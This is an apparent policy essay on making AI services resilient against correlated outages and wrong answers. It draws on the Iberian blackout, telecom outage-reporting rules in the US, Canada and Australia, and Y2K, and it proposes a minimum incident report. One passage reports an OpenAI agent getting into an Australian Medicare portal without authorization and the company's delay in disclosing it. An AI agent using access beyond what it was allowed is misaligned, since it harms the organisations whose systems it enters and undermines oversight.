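Even the European scale for grading grid incidents would not have recorded the high voltage or the earlier swings. Voltage more than 10% above normal counts on that scale only once it has lasted 30 seconds, and Spain's high voltage lasted 16 seconds, according to the part of the panel's report reproduced in gruizlegal's *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026).

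Some conventional plants missed their targets, however, and many protection settings differed from the requirements. Red Eléctrica (2025) acknowledged that its daily calculations assumed every plant complied. Libertad Digital's *La CNMC abre expediente a Red Electrica* (2026) reports that the Spanish regulator, CNMC, argues the existing rules and tools could have prevented the blackout. Red Eléctrica blames the regulator for failing to update a voltage procedure from 2000, according to Cándido, in *Spain's competition regulator adds renewables sector to sanctioning proceedings for 2025 blackout*. Both complaints have some support, since some plants broke the rules and the rules required too little of others.

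### Restart plans and fines

Spain began its recovery with power from France and Morocco, then used its own black-start plants. Portugal started with two black-start plants of its own. Bialek puts full restoration at up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports that CNMC called the Spanish recovery "swift and effective", but found that nobody had comprehensively tested the process and that some plants in the plan were unavailable when operators needed them. CNMC asked Red Eléctrica to prevent overlapping maintenance at these plants.

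Enforcement has been much slower than the recovery. CNMC had opened 66 cases by mid-May 2026, but stressed that a suspected violation did not mean a company had caused the blackout. Red Eléctrica could face a fine of up to €60 million (Renascença, *Espanha. Supervisor responsabiliza Red Eléctrica por falha grave no apagão*, 2026). By comparison, the oil company Repsol alone planned to claim €175 million in losses (González, *Spain's competition watchdog opens nearly 100 sanctioning proceedings over 2025 blackout*, 2026).

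El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported that, nineteen months after the blackout, CNMC had calculated its first proposed fines but had not yet sent them to the companies. The fines were for minor violations, with a maximum of €600,000 according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026).

### Grid rules translated for AI

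No regulator appears to require AI providers to meet an N-1 rule. The grid's main protections could translate like this:

| Grid | AI services |
|---|---|
| N-1 criterion | An essential service keeps working after losing any one provider, model or data center |
| Reserves | Providers keep capacity free that they can use within minutes |
| Load shedding | Software pauses less urgent uses in fixed steps as waiting times grow |
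| Islanding | A hospital cuts its outside connections and runs a smaller model on its own machines |
| Black start | A provider restarts without help from its own AI and reconnects customers in groups |
| GridEx | Providers, customers and authorities rehearse a shared failure |

Suppose a region's hospitals send 900 requests a minute to three AI providers, each of which can handle 400. If one fails, the other two can handle 800, so software has to delay 100 of the less urgent requests each minute. But if two of the providers rent the same data center, one fault there leaves capacity for only 400. An N-1 rule for AI therefore has to cover shared equipment as well as companies, just as grid planners test for the loss of two lines on one tower.

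Load shedding also has to suit the failure. Pausing less urgent work relieves an overload, but it does nothing to correct wrong answers.

Restart plans need regular tests, as the unavailable Spanish plants showed. Engineers who normally use their provider's own model to find faults should practice repairing the service without it. Backup providers could coordinate maintenance so they aren't all short of capacity on the same day.

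NERC has run the GridEx exercise every two years since 2011. Staff from hundreds of organizations respond to simulated cyber and physical attacks without affecting the real grid, and executives and officials discuss the decisions they would face. A similar exercise for AI failures could reveal that two hospitals expect help from the same engineers, or that nobody knows who may order load shedding. Checking whether a backup starts would still require a technical test.

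### Where the comparison breaks down

Frequency is nearly the same throughout a connected grid and falls when demand exceeds supply, so a cheap device plugged into any socket can detect a shortage of power within seconds. Waiting times give an AI provider a similar warning of overload. There is no similar warning for wrong answers, which an AI service can give while every measurement of speed and capacity looks normal.

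The Iberian blackout also shows that it matters where people take measurements. Albustami and Taha simulated 185 disturbances on four model grids. Using voltage readings from inside the power plants, they could certify that 110 of the disturbances would not make further plants disconnect, but they could certify none using readings from the main grid alone. An AI provider that checks only its own servers may likewise miss an error that appears when a hospital combines the model with its own records and instructions.

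A power transformer can last 40 years with the same known limits, while an AI provider may replace a model within months. If a standard takes two years to write and a provider releases a new model every six months, four new models will be out before the standard takes effect. A rule that requires a result, such as deciding every urgent case within an hour, stays useful for longer than one that describes a particular model.

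Grid companies can usually recover the cost of required equipment through charges that a regulator approves. The regulator can also adjust those payments as an incentive. Spain's regulator, the CNMC, cut the incentive payment of the grid operator Red Eléctrica for 2025 by 84%, according to Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026). AI providers have no guaranteed income of this kind, so one that keeps spare chips idle has to charge more than its rivals or accept a lower profit.

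Full N-1 protection would be expensive, because each of three equal providers would need 50% spare capacity. Protecting only essential services is much cheaper. If these make up 10% of each provider's load, each would need spare capacity equal to only 5% of its load to cover half of a failed provider's essential work.

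## Outage reporting and information sharing

A rule about shared equipment is hard to apply if nobody knows what equipment the providers share. Grid planners can look up which lines run on the same towers, but AI customers have no such record of the data centers, networks and software behind each model. Telephone regulators get similar information by requiring companies to report large outages and explain what caused them.

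### When a US phone company must report

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has required outage reports from wireline phone companies since 1992 and from wireless, cable and satellite companies since 2004. Under the general threshold set by the FCC (2004), companies must report an outage if it lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects at least 900,000 user-minutes (the number of users multiplied by the outage's length in minutes).

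Suppose a digger cuts a cable at 9:00 and 25,000 customers lose phone service. If the company restores it at 9:35, the outage totals 25,000 × 35 = 875,000 user-minutes, and the company doesn't have to report it. One more minute would bring the total to 900,000 and make the outage reportable. An outage that cuts off 50,000 customers for 20 minutes totals a million user-minutes but is too short to be reportable. If an outage could affect a 911 call center, the company has to report it if it lasts at least 30 minutes, even if few customers lost service.

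The Code of Federal Regulations' *Outage reporting requirements* requires a company to send a short notice within 120 minutes of discovering a reportable outage, an initial report within 72 hours and a final report within 30 days. If the outage could affect a 911 center, the company must also warn the center within 30 minutes. Companies that carry calls over the internet usually have 24 hours to send the first notice.

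The first notice covers basics such as the time, the place and the number of customers who may be affected. The cause isn't due until the final report, so engineers don't have to explain a fault while they are still looking for it.

### What the FCC does with the reports

The FCC presumes outage reports are confidential, because they could help attackers and competitors. For years it gave direct access only to the Department of Homeland Security. The FCC's *Disruptions to Communications* (2021) opened the database to other federal agencies, states and tribal nations that need it for emergencies. Each agency gets up to five user accounts, must train its users every year, and may publish only combined figures that don't identify a company.

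The FCC looks for outage patterns across companies. *The Proposed Extension of Part 4 of the Commission’s Rules* (FCC, 2012) reports that wireline outages were rising by 3.5% a month in 2008. An industry committee traced most of the increase to damaged cables and published ways to prevent such damage. Over six months, the estimated number of 911 calls lost to these outages fell by more than 40%.

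Reports from 2005 and 2006 revealed many failures in backup circuits, which carry traffic when the main ones break. Customers don't notice a failed backup while the main circuit works, so these failures could have gone on for a long time. After the FCC asked the industry to fix the problem, the number of failures fell by more than 65%.

These figures probably overstate the benefit of reporting. The FCC intervened when a type of outage was unusually common, and some of those types would have become less common anyway. It also had no comparison group, and it published the figures to justify extending its rules to internet calls.

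Phone companies objected that competition already gave them enough reason to be reliable. The FCC replied that even a well-motivated company lacks the data to spot trends across the industry. This is a better argument than the before-and-after figures. It also applies to AI, because Anthropic can examine every error on its own servers without learning that a rival had the same fault an hour earlier.

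Reporting also takes time away from repairs. During disasters, phone companies send daily updates to a separate FCC system, and the FCC suspends their ordinary outage reports. These updates were voluntary until February 2025, when they became compulsory for most phone companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cellular Network Outage Reporting and Restoration During Disasters* (2025). In May 2026, the FCC stopped requiring the final report and added a one-click option to report "no change", according to TV Technology's *FCC Votes to Update Disaster Information Reporting System*.

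### Rogers and the promise of mutual help

On 8 July 2022, an outage at the Canadian company Rogers left nearly all its customers without service for 15 hours, according to Global News. Engineers had removed a filter from a router during a planned upgrade. The router then flooded the core network with routing data, and the core crashed. Rogers ran its wireless and wired services over the same core, and its engineers needed that core to reach the broken equipment.

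An independent review by the consultancy Xona Partners later found that Rogers had first rated the upgrade as high risk. Rogers' software lowered the rating to "low" after the earlier stages went well. CrowdStrike similarly gained confidence from earlier updates that had never used the faulty part.

Rivals offered to help, but Rogers said that it couldn't move its customers to their networks because it had lost access to the systems it needed, and that no rival could have absorbed its more than 10 million wireless users at once. Because Rogers' towers were still transmitting, many phones stayed connected to them and didn't search for another network when their owners called 911.

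The Canadian government gave the large carriers 60 days to agree on how they would help one another. In September 2022, they signed a memorandum that covers mutual assistance, communication with the public, and emergency roaming, which lets one company's customers use another's network. The agreement could help after a regional failure, but it did not create the spare capacity that a repeat of the Rogers outage would require. A mutual-assistance agreement between AI providers would not create spare capacity either.

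The memorandum is also a poor source of information. CRTC's *Mandatory notification and reporting of major telecommunications service outages* (2025), a decision by Canada's telecommunications regulator, notes that the memorandum's notification process is voluntary, defines outages narrowly and applies only when companies need roaming or other help. The United States had a similar voluntary agreement on roaming and mutual aid from 2016 and made it compulsory for wireless companies in 2022.

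The CRTC introduced temporary reporting rules in March 2023 and adopted permanent ones in September 2025. Companies must report outages that last at least 30 minutes and total at least 600,000 user-minutes, so a Canadian company would have to report the 35-minute cable cut that falls just short of the US threshold. According to Barchart, companies must give notice within two hours and explain the outage within 30 days of restoring service.

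Two details of the Canadian rules matter for AI. A company that sells network access to other carriers has to count those carriers' customers as well as its own. Under the same rule, a cloud company would count the people who lost access to ChatGPT because of a fault in its cloud. But the CRTC counts only a complete loss of service, leaving out slow or unreliable service because that is hard to define and measure.

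The permanent rules were due to start on 4 November 2025. Several carriers and the satellite company Telesat asked for changes, and the CRTC combined their applications in February 2026. A staff letter, CRTC's *Telecom* (2026), was still requesting information for the review in late March.

### Two failures at Optus

On 8 November 2023, about 10 million customers of the Australian company Optus lost phone or internet service for up to 14 hours. Optus's routers had disconnected themselves after a large number of routing changes exceeded preset limits. More than 2,000 people could not reach Triple Zero, the emergency number, and Optus later paid over A$12 million in penalties.

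A government review in 2024 recommended a "custodian" to oversee the emergency-call system from the caller's phone to the ambulance service, and the government accepted the recommendation. New rules on how companies must keep customers informed during major outages took effect at the end of that year.

On 18 September 2025, an upgrade to an Optus firewall blocked calls to Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number, in several parts of the country. Ordinary calls still worked, so the network looked healthy. A review led by Kerry Schott for the Optus board found that 455 emergency calls had failed over about 14 hours. Reports linked at least two deaths to the failure. Customers had told Optus's call center that they couldn't reach Triple Zero, but staff didn't pass the warnings on. Optus's first emails to the government went to an address that was no longer in use and mentioned only about ten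 failed calls.

Parliament gave the custodian legal powers the following month. Since 1 November 2025, carriers have also had to report such failures to the regulator and emergency services as they happen. The reforms after 2023 didn't prevent the 2025 failure, although the most relevant one was not yet law. It is too early to judge the later changes because serious failures of this kind are rare.

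The 2025 failure also shows a weakness of measuring outages in user-minutes. If each of the 455 callers counted as one user cut off for the full 14 hours, the total would be about 380,000 user-minutes, less than half the US threshold. Canada avoids this problem by requiring carriers to tell emergency call centers about every failure that affects only 911 service, however short or small. An AI rule would need a similar exception for hospitals and emergency services.

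### Why people report their own mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding their clearance to land. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn other airlines.

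The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. NASA runs it because NASA cannot punish anyone. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes their names and publishes warnings. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but not if it involved a crime or an accident.

Denmark's experience suggests that this kind of protection increases reporting. A 2001 law made aviation reports compulsory and confidential, and protected the people who made them from punishment. The country's air traffic control service received 980 reports the next year, up from 15 the year before. The law introduced the protection and the duty to report together, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the rise.

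Companies share warnings about cyberattacks through information sharing and analysis centers, each of which usually serves one sector, such as banking or electricity. Members label each warning to show who may see it, which can range from named recipients alone to the general public. Insurers that use the same AI model could pool their unusual claims this way.

The difficulty with information-sharing groups is getting members to contribute. Each company gains from other members' warnings whether or not it sends any, and admitting a failure may help its rivals or lead to a lawsuit. Voluntary outage-reporting trials for US phone companies ran for four years before 2004, but the FCC found that participation was "spotty" and the information very poor.

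Legal protection alone doesn't ensure that companies share information. A 2015 US law shielded companies from some lawsuits when they shared cyber threat data, much as a 1998 law had done for Y2K warnings. But the number of participants in the government's automated sharing program fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the amount of data shared fell by 93%, according to the Homeland Security inspector general. Much of the drop in data came from one federal agency that stopped contributing.

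This evidence favors requiring reports of large AI failures and providing a confidential channel for smaller ones. The channel should be open to engineers and users as well as companies, because staff such as the triage nurses may know about workarounds that their managers don't.

### What AI laws require

As of late 2026, the main AI laws on incidents cover severe harm but contain few provisions on ordinary failures, even when these affect many organizations at once.

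| Law | What a company must report | First report due | A plain outage | A spell of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of rights, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Only if it causes such harm | Only if it causes such harm |
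| EU AI Act and code of practice, most powerful general models | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days under the code | Only if it causes such harm | Only if it causes such harm |
| California's SB 53 | Mainly catastrophic harm, injury from stolen models or loss of control, and dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | No | No, in ordinary cases |
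| New York's RAISE Act | Closely follows California's list | 72 hours | No | No, in ordinary cases |

High-risk systems under the EU AI Act include those that decide who gets public benefits. If a model wrongly refused 2,400 claims because it mixed up dates, the duty to report would depend on whether the refusals caused serious harm or broke laws that protect fundamental rights. The number of refusals alone would not trigger the duty. The EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, so this duty has little practical effect yet.

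Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required companies that provide the most powerful general models to report serious incidents without undue delay. This applies even to companies that don't sign the voluntary code of practice, which Meta refused to do. Similar reporting requirements took effect in California under SB 53 in January 2026 and will take effect in New York under the RAISE Act in January 2027. California keeps individual reports out of public records and plans to publish anonymous summaries each year from 2027.

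Cybersecurity law may cover outages that the AI laws miss. EU rules require cloud companies to report any complete outage of more than 30 minutes, with an early warning due within 24 hours. A model that customers reach over the internet may count as a cloud service, as it probably does under the Data Act. But these rules would do little about wrong answers from a service that stays online.

### The record so far

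Without a general duty to report, the public has to rely on what companies choose to publish and what others piece together from it.

OpenAI's reports on its own outages are among the better sources. Its account of the 23 July 2026 outage gives times to the minute and explains that maintenance at an outside provider spread to network devices it was not meant to touch. But OpenAI wrote only that "some users" had trouble. It also did not name the provider, so another AI company that rents from the same provider could not tell from the report that it faced the same risk.

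News-based databases are less reliable. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news about AI incidents. The AI-generated summary in its entry *Simultaneous Outage Hits Major AI Services Worldwide* dates the September 2026 outages to 3 June 2024. Anyone using the entry to count outages by year would put them more than two years too early. The summary also describes a possible link to Microsoft's cloud as unconfirmed. The monitor does classify a plain outage as an AI incident, so its scope is wider than that of the laws above.

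Companies can also be slow to tell the organizations they affect. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but OpenAI didn't tell the Australian government until September. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would shorten such a delay only if the company noticed the access promptly, so providers also need to record what their agents do and review those records.

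### A minimum report

A useful AI report could be short. The numbers in this table are only examples.

| | Outage | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 30 minutes and 900,000 user-minutes, or 30 minutes without service for a hospital or emergency service | 10,000 wrong answers, or a model withdrawn because of its answers |
| First notice | Two hours after discovery | 24 hours after the provider has good reason to suspect a fault, with a warning to customers at the same time |
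| Shared dependencies | Data center, cloud region and network supplier | Base model, recent updates and other products that use the model |
| Cause | Within 30 days | Within 30 days, including why tests missed it |
| Public part | Times, products, number of users and general cause | The same, and how to recognize an affected answer |
| Confidential part | Names of suppliers, locations and security details | Details that an attacker could use |

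AI outages are often partial, so the provider should multiply user-minutes by the share of requests that failed. This share is easier to measure than the quality of a bad phone line because software already records the errors. OpenAI's July outage lasted 402 minutes from the first errors to full recovery. If a tenth of requests had failed throughout, the outage would have crossed the threshold of 900,000 user-minutes with about 22,400 users (22,400 × 402 × 0.1 ≈ 900,000).

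That threshold is low for a service with hundreds of millions of users. A regulator could raise it if there were too many reports to read, but starting low would help the regulator find small faults that several providers share.

The table also counts wrong answers because a provider that has to report every withdrawn model may be tempted to leave a bad one running. The threshold for wrong answers is harder to set, since the provider often can't tell which answers were wrong. Only its customers know what happened next, so they need a way to report to the same authority. If ten insurers each reported a few odd claims of the same kind, the total would be far below 10,000, but the authority could ask the provider to look for more.

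Unauthorized entry by an agent into another organization's systems needs a separate reporting rule, because the agent's service may still be working normally and giving correct answers. The provider should tell that organization directly, within perhaps 72 hours of discovery, and check whether other copies of the agent have done the same elsewhere.

The entry on shared dependencies is the most valuable for preventing correlated failures, and also the most sensitive. With this entry required, Anthropic and SpaceXAI would each have had to name the data centers involved in the September outages, and a regulator could have checked within days whether they were the same. But an attacker could use a public list of those buildings to find where one strike could stop several providers. The regulator could instead publish how many large providers depend on one site or supplier, without naming it,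 and warn customers who use one of those providers as a backup for another.

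## Why firms underinvest in resilience, and what Y2K showed

A company can learn from an outage report that its backup shares a data center with its main provider. It still has to decide whether a more independent backup is worth the money, and it often has reasons to spend less than would be best for everyone.

### Why a sensible firm buys too little

Firms underinvest in resilience partly because much of the harm from an outage falls on others. Suppose a company uses AI to process medical claims for 200 clinics. One bad outage a year costs the company $50,000 in lost fees and costs the clinics $400,000 in late payments. A backup costing $100,000 a year would prevent all $450,000 in losses, but the company would lose $50,000 a year by buying it.

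Competition also pushes firms to cut backups. A rival without a backup has lower costs and can charge less, and in a year without an outage it looks better run. If a serious outage happens in one year out of ten, a manager who cuts the backup and leaves after three years has a 73% chance (0.9³) of leaving before an outage happens.

The clinics could pay more for a reliable service if they could recognize one. But two claims companies may both advertise a second AI provider when only one has checked that its second provider uses different data centers from the first. A clinic that can't tell the companies apart picks the cheaper one, so the careful company gets nothing for its extra spending.

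Software contracts also commonly cap the damages a supplier owes at roughly what the customer paid over the previous year. After CrowdStrike's faulty update in July 2024, Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million, and CrowdStrike replied that their contract capped its liability at less than $10 million. In 2025 a Georgia judge let most of Delta's lawsuit go ahead, including a claim of gross negligence, which such caps often don't cover. Without caps, a provider that charges $20 a month couldn't offer its service, because one customer could claim millions. But caps also leave the provider with little financial reason to prevent the largest losses.

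Finally, firms may expect a government rescue if they all fail together, a problem economists call "too many to fail". Suppose a failure costs a firm 1,000, and the government would cover 700 of that in a general failure but nothing if the firm failed alone. A failure then costs the firm 300 if it uses the most popular provider and 1,000 if it uses an unusual one, so the popular provider is cheaper even if it fails twice as often.

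### Twenty firms that depend on one another

A firm's protection can also lose its value because other firms are unprotected. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) starts with the example of airlines. An airline can screen the bags it checks in, but a bomb may arrive in a bag from another airline. The bag containing the bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 started in Malta, and nobody inspected it when it changed planes in Frankfurt and London.

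Their version for computer networks is closer to the AI case, because one fault can spread to every firm. Suppose 20 firms feed the output of their AI systems into one another's records. A bad fault costs a firm 1,000, and a second fault adds no further harm. Each unprotected firm has a 10% chance of causing its own fault, and every firm has a 5% chance of catching one from each other unprotected firm. A firm can pay 60 to prevent its own faults, but this doesn't protect it from faults that start at other firms.

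If *k* of the other firms are unprotected, protection is worth

0.10 × 1,000 × 0.95ᵏ

Protection makes no difference if a fault arrives from outside, so the last term is the chance that none does. Protection costs 60. It is worth 100 if all 19 other firms protect themselves (*k* = 0), but only 100 × 0.95¹⁹, or about 38, if none of them do.

If none of the 20 firms is protected, no firm gains by protecting itself first. Each unprotected firm loses about 660 on average, which is 1,000 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.95¹⁹). A firm that protects itself alone pays 60 and still expects to lose about 623 to faults from other firms, for a total of 683. If all 20 protected themselves, each would pay 60 and lose nothing.

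The cost of protection determines how hard this problem is to solve.

| Cost of protection | What each firm does | Cheapest outcome for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Below 38 | Protects itself whatever the others do | All protect |
| 38 to 100 | Protects itself only if enough others do | All protect |
| 100 to 660 | Stays unprotected even if all others protect | All protect |
| Above 660 | Stays unprotected | None protect |

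If protection costs 60, each firm will pay for it as long as it is confident that the others will too. At a cost of 150, a firm won't pay even if all the others have, because protection would save it only 100. Its protection would also save the others 950 (19 × 5% × 1,000), but it has no reason to count their savings.

The problem gets worse as the network grows. With 100 firms, being the only protected one is worth less than 1.

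The model assumes identical firms and perfect protection against a firm's own faults, so its numbers are only illustrations. It also describes faults that spread from firm to firm. When one provider's outage stops every firm directly, a firm can instead have less reason to protect itself if the others are protected. Kunreuther and Heal found the same incentive in vaccination, where a person gains little from a vaccine if everyone else has had it. Similarly, a hospital has less reason to keep paper forms if all its neighbors keep them, because it can send its patients to those hospitals.

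### Comparing the remedies

**Liability** makes a firm pay for the harm it causes others. The last unprotected firm in the example would face an average bill of 1,050, including its own losses, so it would pay 60 to avoid it. But someone has to prove where the fault came from. Investigators needed many months to trace the bag on Pan Am 103, and a wrong figure that has passed through three companies' AI systems may be harder to trace. A small firm may also go bankrupt before it pays.

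**Insurance** usually covers a customer's losses whoever caused them, so an insurer gives a firm a discount only for the losses that protection prevents at that firm. If no other firm is protected, the discount is 38, less than the 60 that protection costs. A single insurer covering all 20 firms could require each of them to have protection, which would save far more than it cost, but that insurer could also face 20 claims at once.

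Insurers limit this risk through waiting periods and exclusions. Cyber policies often cover lost business only after an outage has lasted eight to twelve hours, so such a policy would have paid nothing for outages as short as those of 3 September 2026. Many policies also exclude failures of the power grid or the internet's main networks. In late 2025, several large insurers asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies. After the CrowdStrike outage, the insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, had lost $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10–20% of it.

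**Minimum standards** work even when protection costs more than 100, because firms no longer have a choice. If protection costs 60, firms should welcome a rule that binds everyone. An industry association could achieve the same result if its members refused to exchange data with unprotected firms, much as Kunreuther and Heal suggest that airlines could refuse unscreened bags. Deciding what to require is difficult, because a rule that suits hospitals would waste money at a company that recommends films.

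If nobody is protected, a **subsidy or fine** of 23 would make protection worthwhile for each firm, since 60 − 23 is less than 38. If every firm complies, nobody pays the fine, but a subsidy for all 20 would cost 460.

A government could spend less by paying only the first few firms. Heal and Kunreuther's follow-up, also called *Interdependent Security*, examines the smallest group that can tip all the others into protecting themselves. In this example, that group has ten firms. Once they are protected, protection is worth 63 to each remaining firm, and the rest will pay for it themselves. If the government recruited the ten one at a time and paid each just enough to get it to protect itself, the subsidies would total about 120. This works only when protection costs less than 100.

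**Disclosure** helps clinics choose the claims company with the better backup. But in the twenty-firm example, a firm that learns only five of the others are protected may cancel its own protection, because it now knows that protection is worth just 49.

A minimum standard looks like the most reliable remedy for faults that spread between essential services, with disclosure to show which firms comply. Liability is better suited to failures with one obvious source.

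### Outages that are cheaper to bear

A minimum standard can also make people pay too much. Suppose a marketing agency loses $2,000 for each hour without its AI model, and the model is down for 20 hours a year. A backup that costs $60,000 a year would prevent at most $40,000 in losses. The real loss may be smaller, because staff can do some of the delayed work the next day. The agency should accept the outages if its clients don't lose anything from them.

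A firm underinvests when it spends less than is justified by the total harm, including harm to others. Sometimes that total is too small to justify much spending. In the twenty-firm example, protection that cost each firm 700 would be a waste even if every firm bought it.

Critics say this kind of waste happened on a huge scale in the 1990s, when companies and governments prepared for the year 2000 (Y2K) computer problem.

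### The Y2K fault

Early programmers saved scarce storage by writing years with two digits, so 1968 became 68. Many of their programs were still in use in the 1990s. In 2000, a program that calculated the age of a child born in 1995 would subtract 95 from 00 and get the wrong answer. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, describes a 104-year-old American who was invited to join a class for four-year-olds in 1992 because her records gave her birth year as "88". Thomas is a software engineer who led Deloitte's international Y2K services.

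Y2K threatened common-cause failures because programmers everywhere had used the same shortcut. Backup equipment with the same design as the main equipment offered little protection, because it would misread the same date.

Programmers could repair a system by storing four digits for every year. A cheaper repair kept two digits and added a rule, for example that 00 to 19 meant 2000 to 2019. This only postponed the problem. Under that rule, the system would read 2020 as 1920.

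Finding the faults was harder than fixing them. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About 83 used dates, and roughly three of those had a fault. Companies could also set their clocks forward to see what broke. When Chrysler did this at a car plant in 1997, the security system stopped letting anyone in or out.

Nobody knows what all this cost. The US Commerce Department estimated American spending at $100 billion, while the research firm Gartner put it at $150–225 billion, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). John Koskinen, who coordinated the US government's response, thought the world had spent about $200 billion, assuming that the United States accounted for roughly half (Office of International Information Programs, *What Happened to Y2K?*, 2000). Other estimates of the world total go as high as $500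 billion.

These figures also mix repairs with purchases that companies would have made anyway. Many organizations replaced old systems a few years early instead of fixing them. Counting the full price of a new system as a Y2K cost overstates what the fault cost and ignores the benefit of a better system.

### How so many organizations moved together

Everyone had the same Y2K deadline, and nobody could postpone it. Most companies aimed to finish by December 1998, which would leave a year to deal with problems they had missed.

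Auditors and regulators turned Y2K from a technical problem into one for company directors. By 1997, most audit firms had warned that they wouldn't approve a client's accounts without evidence that its important systems would work in 2000. The SEC told US companies that the laws against misleading investors also covered statements about Y2K, and took action against brokers that failed to report their readiness. Visa prepared monthly fines for banks whose systems couldn't handle cards that expired in 2000.

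Companies were reluctant to share what they found because a mistaken statement could lead to a lawsuit. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of October 1998 limited their liability for statements made in good faith and eased concerns that sharing information with competitors would break antitrust law. A second law, in July 1999, discouraged lawsuits over Y2K failures.

The secrecy continued after the 1998 act. Four months later, the committee's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* described "extreme reluctance" to disclose readiness in some key sectors. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations and the World Bank helped set up, reported that most private organizations kept their detailed test data from outsiders.

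US agencies and trade associations prepared for Y2K through more than 20 working groups, each covering one sector. Banks checked whether phone companies were ready, phone companies checked power companies, and power companies checked banks and phone companies. In spring 1999, securities firms ran trades through their systems as if the date had already changed, which tested the connections between firms as well as each firm's own repairs.

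About 120 countries sent delegates to a United Nations meeting on Y2K in December 1998. Koskinen thought half of them weren't sure what the problem meant. More than 170 countries came to the next meeting, in June 1999, and by then nearly all had serious programs under way. As the date changed, 159 countries reported their status to the cooperation center.

Officials also had to prevent panic. *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, in the Canberra Times, quotes Australian officials who thought the greatest immediate threat was that businesses and consumers would lose confidence. Some people stockpiled goods, and at least one bank ran out of cash and closed for a day.

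### Was the money wasted?

The date change did not seriously disrupt any country's essential services, but many smaller things went wrong. A repair at the Pentagon introduced a fault that stopped it from processing satellite intelligence for two and a half hours.

In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin, who had doubted the threat before 2000, argues that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. His main evidence is that countries and small businesses that did little also had few problems. Italy's official Y2K body, for example, first met in February 1999, eleven months before the deadline, and Italy had no serious trouble.

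Quiggin also thinks the evidence was available in time. Gartner had predicted that 35% of failures would happen during 1999, as systems began to process later dates, which implied about twice as many in 2000. No critical system was reported to have failed in 1999, so by that ratio none should have been expected to fail in 2000. Quiggin would have repaired in advance the few systems that couldn't be allowed to stop and fixed the rest when they failed.

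The people who ran the repairs have several replies, and Quiggin answers some of them.

| Reply | Quiggin's answer or another weakness |
|---|---|
| Low-spending countries used fewer digital systems | This may be true of poor countries, but computers were everywhere in Italy |
| Late starters used tools and test results from countries that had started early | If that worked so well, Australia could have waited too |
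| Italy spent more than critics think: $97 per telephone line in 1999, compared with $195 in the United States | The figures cover only 1999, and the United States had done much of its work before then |
| Countries hid their failures out of embarrassment | This may explain missing reports of small faults, but not of large ones |

The second reply is stronger than Quiggin allows. In 1996, repairing a line of code in a large business system cost $1 to $2, and by the end it cost a few cents because programmers had written tools to do it. Early testing also showed what late starters could ignore. Koskinen said it took about a year of tests to establish that elevators were safe. Australia could have saved money by waiting, but if every country had waited, there would have been no tools or test results to borrow. Italy's success therefore doesn't show that the world could have spent as little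 as Italy did.

Waiting to make repairs was riskier for large organizations. Koskinen said that the major banks had worked on their systems for several years, and that Los Angeles County expected that about 60% of its systems would have stopped without repairs. These claims come from people with an interest in defending the work, as does the Senate committee's conclusion that the spending was justified. But his examples concern payroll, benefits and banking systems that plainly used dates, and Quiggin also supports repairing the most critical systems in advance.

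His case is stronger for small businesses and for the chips inside machines. In early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of those chips to fail, but by the end of the year tests suggested a failure rate of 0.001%. Much of the checking turned out to be unnecessary, although nobody could have known that without doing enough of it first.

Fixing failures as they occur also depends on people noticing them. From January 2000, software used in nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results in tests for Down's syndrome. Women at high risk were told they needed no further tests. According to Thomas, the fault was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of affected babies. This correctness failure shows why a system that appears to work may still need checking in advance.

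No good study settles whether the Y2K work was worth the money overall. In *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, Quiggin says that almost no peer-reviewed research compared the costs and benefits, and that few people have changed their minds. Most likely, repairing the main financial and government systems was worth it and a sizable part of the other work was not.

### Why firms overspent this time

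Y2K seems to contradict the idea that firms underinvest in resilience. Quiggin attributes this to reversed incentives. Everyone knew about the fault, so a manager who ignored it and suffered a failure would be blamed and probably sued. A manager who spent too much risked almost nothing, because if nothing went wrong, the spending could be credited for it. Koskinen similarly defended the managers, arguing that nobody whose systems had failed in January 2000 could have excused it by pointing to the money saved.

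This also helps explain why concern was greatest in English-speaking countries, where people rely more on lawsuits to settle who pays for harm.

Companies face much less blame for AI failures, because they can point to the provider and to all the other companies that were down at the same time. Stronger liability would change that, but Y2K suggests it could also lead firms to buy protection mainly to defend themselves in court.

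### What carries over to AI

| | Y2K | Correlated AI failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Known in advance | Usually unknown until it happens |
| Date | 1 January 2000 for most systems | Unknown |
| Test | Set the clock forward | Simulate chosen faults, which may be the wrong ones |
| Repair | Mostly once | Again whenever a model or supplier changes |

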